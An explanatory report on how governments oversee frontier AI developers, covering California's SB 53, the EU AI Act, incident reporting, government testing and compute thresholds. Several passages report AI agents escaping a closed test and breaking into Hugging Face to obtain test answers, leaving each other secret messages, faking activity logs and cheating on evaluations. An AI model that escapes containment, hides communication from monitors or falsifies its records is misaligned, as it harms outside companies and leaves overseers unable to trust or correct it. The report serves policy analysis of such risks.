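# Government oversight of powerful AI: which developers and models it should cover, and what it may see

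## What does it mean for a regulator to watch an AI developer?

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a public authority continually observes AI models and the companies that build them. The authority can question developers, inspect what they do and run tests. Debate centres on frontier models, which Sexton (2026) describes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. Few companies make them. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Staff at those companies know far more than any government about what the models can do and how well the models' safeguards work.

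Two events in 2026 illustrated that imbalance. In April Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of technology firms. The company feared cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, had got out of a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that one of the models involved was still unreleased.

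### How a model is made, and who knows what

A developer builds a model in stages, which overlap in practice. It first gathers text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filters out what it does not want. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its predictions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Outsiders often learn neither that figure nor what the data contained. The data matter for safety, and the report cites research in which filtering them kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological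 threats. Someone who cannot see a company's data will struggle to tell whether it has taken the same precaution.

Pretraining produces a base model, which the developer then refines. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Outsiders get only the version that passed, but the developer also knows which safety problems came up in earlier versions and how the model scored on unpublished tests.

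Releasing a model narrows the gap between what its developer knows and what outsiders know. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once the public can use a model, users report faults, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Outsiders may even learn things that the developer does not know. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, for example, may struggle to track how people use them. For that reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, suggests looking to the firms that host such models for this information.

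A model that stays inside the company gives off none of these signals. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, can begin well before release, and the strongest systems may be unreleased. Anthropic has stated that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions this and lists information that companies should disclose and that outsiders mostly cannot find out. The list includes how long a model works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it.

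Kwon and Casper add that companies often use model versions internally that comply with any request, and may let these versions read proprietary code or launch training runs. A regulator cannot reliably discover on its own that such a system exists. It can get information only by asking, but it needs that information to know what to ask for.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much more a developer can know than outsiders do. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know who had carried it out, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the break-in, and the staff on call decided that the test could go on. But OpenAI misjudged the warning signs, and a regulator who saw them might have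 misjudged them too.

Reading all of a developer's files would still leave a lot unknown. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. In most sciences, outsiders who doubt a result can repeat the work, but doing so for a single leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. To know what a model can do, a regulator needs access to the model as well as the files.

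### Oversight, rules and licences

Regulation covers several things that a government can do separately. Oversight means seeing and checking what a developer does. A substantive rule requires or forbids certain conduct. For instance, it might require a developer to guard its weights against theft to a certain standard. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

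Regulators of older industries tend to combine monitoring with other powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear sites with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Kwon and Casper use both examples to show how early other regulators get access to information. But both agencies also set rules and grant permissions, which may be why a proposal to inspect AI companies so easily sounds like a proposal to license them.

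A government can watch developers without doing either. According to Sexton, the US federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models in May 2026, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models to keep policymakers informed. Some developers also cooperated voluntarily in deeper checks. This oversight was weak because a company could decline to take part.

It also didn't last long in that form. In June President Donald Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release. Fatimah reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and that Anthropic had to withdraw two models over security concerns. If officials who examine a model can also delay or block its release, the developer is close to needing a licence, whatever the arrangement is called.

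California has stayed closer to pure oversight. Its 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law also provides for transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The state largely lets each company choose its tests and safeguards, then holds the company to its published framework.

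Sources disagree about how well SB 53 lets the government check what companies do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and empowering public bodies to verify their claims.

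ARI's reading seems closer to the text of the law. Kwon and Casper also found that developers must give the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and they found no mechanism for independent verification. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. The law lets the state see a good deal of information, but California still has to build much of its capacity to check it.

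### The evidence dilemma

The case for watching first and writing detailed rules later rests on what Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government may lock in ineffective policies if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Oversight can ease this choice by producing the missing evidence. If companies have to describe their tests, report their accidents and submit to checks, lawmakers can use that information to decide whether to demand more.

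Toner and Fist argued along these lines in 2023, after a series of workshops with people from universities, civil society and industry. (Toner was then on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent.) They judged it too early to require licences for training or to fix safety requirements, because nobody had mature methods for managing the risks of frontier models, government agencies were short of expertise, and heavy duties would tempt developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. They proposed starting with a register in which developers would give the government details of large models, including those still being planned. Running the register would also teach officials about the subject, leaving the government better prepared if it later had to regulate.

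Waiting has become riskier since SB 53 passed. Singer and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical then are now on record: models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Some scholars doubt that disclosure does much to address such risks. Bommasani and colleagues report these scholars' worry about "transparency washing", in which openness is pursued in place of real change, and accept that transparency alone does not remedy harm. Sexton fears instead that oversight will become "a punitive dragnet", with the government learning more slowly and companies taking their work abroad.

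Both worries have some merit. Evidence helps only if somebody has the power to act on it, and companies will volunteer less to an authority that punishes them for what they reveal. The case for starting with oversight is that a badly designed duty to report probably does less damage than a badly designed rule about how to build a model, and is easier to withdraw. But oversight does not fully resolve the dilemma, because someone still has to decide at the outset which companies to watch. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices on that point to shape its handling of AI risk for years.

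### Deciding whom to watch

Legislators usually use a threshold to decide which developers and models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value, so that whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. In AI law the quantity has mostly been training compute, and the value is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

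Regulators used numerical thresholds long before AI. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Bank supervisors' real concern is whether one bank's collapse would bring down others. The law uses total assets as a proxy for that risk because they can be read off the balance sheet and the risk itself cannot. But risk mostly rises gradually, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so a bank with $249 billion in assets gets lighter treatment than one with $251 billion even though the two are about equally dangerous. Size also leaves out much of what makes a bank's failure dangerous. The problem is worse for AI, because nobody can yet fully measure the danger that the threshold is meant to track.

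Regulators also have to compromise because the measures closest to actual harm become available last. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test, and count the people affected only after release. A regulator who waits for these later measures loses the chance to ask for precautions during training.

Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. People also change their behaviour once they know where a threshold is. Toner and Fist recall that when US financial institutions had to report every transaction above $10,000, many customers broke large payments into smaller ones. A threshold for training compute gives developers a similar reason to count their compute in ways that keep them below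 it.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that any useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. They want governments to be able to change what the threshold measures, as well as the cutoff, when the technology changes.

Scrutiny also gives developers above the threshold a reason to worry about confidentiality. A regulator would like to know how a company trains its best models and what it uses them for, but so would its competitors, and details of its safeguards could help people get around them. Any government that oversees AI developers therefore has to decide what it gets to see, which developers and models it covers, and what it keeps confidential.

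## What could a regulator see, and by what means?

A regulator can learn about an AI developer from the company's reports, from employees who speak up, or by testing models and examining the company directly. Most existing law relies on the company's reports. California's SB 53, for example, sets out what a developer must send and by when, and a serious incident tested the law within a year of its signing.

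### Notice of training

A regulator can first learn about a large model before or during training, when a developer with a duty to notify reports roughly how much compute it expects to use. Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, but officials can prepare tests and ask how the company will protect the weights. The register that Toner and Fist proposed in 2023 would have worked this way.

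Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's compute threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a company a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but the company does not have to tell the state that training has started.

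A developer could mislead the regulator by underestimating the size of a planned run, or by presenting one long training effort as several smaller ones. Officials who see only the notice are unlikely to spot either.

### Frameworks and model reports

SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

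When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. A regulator learns from these disclosures what the company has promised and what it reports about its tests. The regulator sees the results only at release, when the company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

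SB 53 leaves companies plenty of room to be vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in November 2025 that the law would let a company write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, although it must give its reasons within 30 days. Because the law provides no systematic verification, ARI expected the state to catch only fairly egregious cases.

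The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, and only the attorney general can sue.

An early dispute shows that outsiders can use published documents to identify a possible violation, but not always to confirm it. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had released such a model, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI disputes this. The group could compare the release with the framework only because the framework was public. Settling the dispute would require someone to inspect the safeguards OpenAI actually had in place, and SB 53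 does not provide for such an inspection.

### Incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

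The reports can be very short. A developer has to give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use of a model.

The law covers only four kinds of event. Three require actual harm. These are tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside any test designed to provoke it.

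The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have met none of these definitions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied them to the incident that month. They thought one could argue that OpenAI's agents had deceived the company. They noted that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, apparently without anticipating an attack on a real business. The hardest element to prove was the increase in catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

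Snow gave that answer before much of the evidence was public. In late August, investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the incident. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That behavior looks much more like deception than anything Arnold and Llerena had evidence of in July.

It also supports their main criticism. Before a company knows whether it must report, it has to decide whether a model deceived it and how much that raises the risk of catastrophe. But officials want the report so that they can investigate those same questions. A company that would rather not report can resolve any doubts in its own favour, and one with poor monitoring may never discover an incident.

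OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta soon described similar breakouts. None of these incidents triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Cal OES told Mission Local that the state never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about routine breaches, but it applies poorly to a model that escapes a test and attacks another company.

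Arnold and Llerena argue that a report this brief takes companies so little work that the law could require it far more often. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, even where no harm resulted. The law could then keep the narrow definitions for longer, more demanding reports. Where a quick report would distract staff from containing the problem, the company could send a bare notice first and the details later.

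### Reports on internal deployment

Incident reports don't cover the ordinary use of a model inside the company. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing. Cal OES could learn about a dangerous model this way well before its release.

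How much a regulator learns depends on how much the company has chosen to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the assessment has no minimum content, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 only partly guards against this, because it requires developers to explain in a framework how they manage risks from internal use, and to follow that framework, but lets them write it themselves.

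Confidentiality rules limit what the state can do with the internal-use summaries. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions in state laws confusing. Internal use is perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and the federal government would take the lead if a serious threat emerged.

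### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator at any time what their company left out. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who goes to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

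SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on a training team can still report a breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But the engineer seems to have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger that doesn't break any rule, which matters because the law leaves companies to write most of the rules.

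A secretive developer could also keep its safety staff away from the most sensitive projects, so that the people with whistleblower protection have little to report. Even a well-placed employee may see only part of what is going on and misread it. A tip is most useful when it gives someone with the power to investigate a reason to do so.

### Testing by governments

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the company's account of the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does this testing. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* describes tests before and after release, for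 which developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model can do for someone who has bypassed them. The center has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

The center and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are also working on better tests. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (July 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data, which reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers in training. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

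A developer could still mislead testers by giving them a weaker version of a model or too little time. The model may also spoil a test on its own. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. An official who sees only a final score could mistake cheating for skill, so testers need the full record of what a model did.

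The American center is poorly placed to do this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a "tiny" division with no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the center more influence and money.

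The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

A House committee voted unanimously in June to write the American center into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was too little, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed amendments to provide $100 million and remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the work required.

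In the European Union, the regulator can get access without an agreement with the company. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is not enough to tell whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

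A developer that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that could be far more than California's $1 million. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement against these developers, so the AI Office has had little time to use its powers.

### Standing examination

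Testing a model shows what it can do, but reveals little about how the company behaves. The METR and Redwood investigators were able to look inside OpenAI after the break-in, but OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that the company limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem, which a regulator would want to know.

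Standing examination would give officials a right to such access before anything goes wrong. The fullest proposal is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 for a federal law. It calls for a dedicated team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks, which are examined even when there is no scandal. The team would conduct scheduled reviews, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

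For compliance assurance, the examiners would check whether a developer is doing what it promised in its published framework. For adequacy assurance, they would check whether that framework meets minimum federal standards. SB 53 sets no minimum standards. A company that promised little and kept its word would pass on compliance but fail on adequacy. ARI would let private bodies help check compliance but would reserve judgments of adequacy for the government because they shape future rules.

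Government teams would also test models, since testing and examining companies can each expose problems the other misses. Tests can show that a model has become dangerously capable while its developer did nothing about it. Examiners can find out that a company never ran the tests it promised.

ARI pays special attention to the automation of AI research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, AI could advance faster than the rules while people check less of that work. Developers would therefore file confidential quarterly reports with figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of its results that a human examines. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to report any material change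 within four business days of discovering it.

ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI filings would be somewhat less reliable, because accountants have long-established rules for measuring revenue and there is no agreed way to measure autonomous research. A developer could shrink its figures by classing some of that research as routine engineering. The reliability of the filings would depend heavily on the measurement rules, which ARI leaves to the regulator.

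In an emergency, ARI would let named senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would stop officials from using a temporary order as an indefinite ban, but they would also force the government to prepare a highly technical case in three days, which would be much easier with examiners who already knew the company.

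The government would do all the examining at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of independent verifiers today. If the regulator later certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, the work could change hands in stages:

| Phase | Who checks compliance in each area of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and one accredited verifier that the developer chooses |
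| Three | Two accredited verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

Even in phase three, the government would conduct some examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. ARI expects the government to run short of examiners before expertise, but the American center has a budget of $10 million a year, so a shortage of both seems more likely.

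Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. ARI tries to keep examiners independent by rotating teams and restricting moves between the regulator and the companies. These rules make it harder for examiners to grow too close to a company, but they don't make examiners willing to confront it.

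### Can officials use what they receive?

California may struggle to use the incident reports it collects, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to review them but gives it no power of its own to demand further documents or inspect a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about a case like the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A developer could file a complete report under SB 53 without disclosing any of this. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to specify what a report must contain.

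They also want governments to share more of what they learn. The EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states make confidentiality agreements with other countries, so American officials could one day benefit from answers the AI Office had compelled companies to give. That could be cheaper than duplicating the AI Office's work, but it would depend on companies trusting several governments with their secrets.

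The state has had trouble telling whether companies obey the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the governor's office in November, presents recommendations not only for wider incident reporting but also for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are only recommendations, but they come close to ARI's position that the government should decide what counts as adequate.

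For this work, California would need many more people who understand frontier models, and AI companies want to hire the same people. One writer of the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report now works at OpenAI.

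## How is training compute counted, and why did it become the usual test?

Legislators favour training compute partly because a developer can calculate it with a simple multiplication. But people disagree about what to include in the total, and that choice can determine whether a law covers a model.

Training compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. It is the total number of operations used in training, not the speed at which they are performed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled.

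### Two ways to estimate it

The first method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a forward pass, in which it uses its weights (also called parameters) to predict what comes next. A backward pass then works out how to adjust them. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a simple formula:

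training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the calculations that relate each token to the others around it, which grow with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a more detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

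The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second at 40% utilisation. They would pass 10^25 operations on the third day and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

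An official can use one method to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have needed a little over two months to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a normal length for a large training run. If Meta had reported a tenth as many operations, the official would have had good reason to ask what else the chips were doing in that time.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are looser, letting a developer choose any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. Such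 an error matters only near the threshold, and leading developers don't stay near it for long. From 2018 to 2024, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the compute used in a typical leading run would grow by 30% in about two months.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 10^24, below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, above both. The hardware method excludes idle experts automatically, because the chips do no arithmetic for them.

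### The argument for compute

OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft both suggested compute thresholds in May 2023, and Microsoft thought one might be "the best option on offer today", as Pistillo and colleagues recount. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case in detail. (Heim also co-wrote the papers by Pistillo and Erben, so the three are less independent than they look.)

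Their most important premise, and by their own account the most disputed, is that compute tracks risk. The link is a chain of correlations. Researchers have found regular patterns, called scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text. Models with smaller errors tend to be better at other tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and more people will depend on it.

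Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only loosely related to harm. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but there is now evidence that it is weakening.

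Developers can also estimate compute before training, because a large run costs too much to start without a plan. The advance warning may be short, though. Erben and colleagues think developers settle a model's basic design one to three months before training, but can state its compute with high confidence only in the last two weeks or so.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is also hard to evade. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but it could more easily make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable. This argument holds only for compute that the rules count. If a developer can move some of the work into a category that isn't counted, it can lower its total without weakening the model.

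In principle, outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies know from their billing records how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without needing to see the customer's data or model design. In practice, governments have relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying these figures. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their training.

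Cloud records would help least where a developer owns its data centres, since the developer would then be supplying its own records. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, which is a further problem for regulators there. Comparing the two estimates is much easier, but the developer supplies the numbers for both, so the comparison will catch mistakes more reliably than fraud.

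The last argument for a compute threshold is that it places the burden on companies that can probably afford safety tests and leaves out most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. But a fixed threshold protects smaller developers less over time, because the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that pace, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million after seven years.

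Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and would use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards were needed. Compute could also trigger a few precautions, such as stronger security, if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would set no compute threshold for harms that have little to do with a model's size, such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring.

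### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set the first compute threshold to take effect. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe the training, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. The threshold applied only until the department set its own technical conditions, which it then had to keep up to date.

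The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler wrote that specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. They doubted that the threshold made sense for biological models, because data quality matters more in biology and many more organisations can afford a training run of that size.

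A separate test covered computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power if it met three conditions: its machines were in a single data centre, a network faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them, and the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, reaches that speed, so the one in the 29-day example would be exactly at the limit. The test let the government learn who was able to train a very large model, even if the owner never reported a training run. A company that split its chips between two sites, each below the limit, would not have had to report them.

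Even this simple measure was ambiguous. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which would put the cluster about 1% below the limit. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would put the cluster at about twice the limit. The order referred to the "theoretical maximum", which seems to favour the higher figure.

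No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, so the American threshold was aimed at future models, which might have dangerous abilities that nobody had yet seen. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but California kept using the 10^26 threshold. The state had already included it in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and included it again in SB 53.

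The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Its AI Act is concerned with models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose the figure to capture the best models on the market when they drafted the law. By July 2024, one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, had officially passed the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

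The AI researcher Sara Hooker objects that neither number has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues don't really dispute this. They recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 because they think the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The Commission has published the calculation behind a third number, 10^23, which it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's preamble mentions models with a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. The totals ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest total because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest had 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23. A threshold based on size alone would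 have ranked these two models in the opposite order.

### What belongs in the total?

When legislators chose these numbers, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 paper by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind. Arguments about the remainder therefore rarely mattered, but developers now spend far more compute on other steps.

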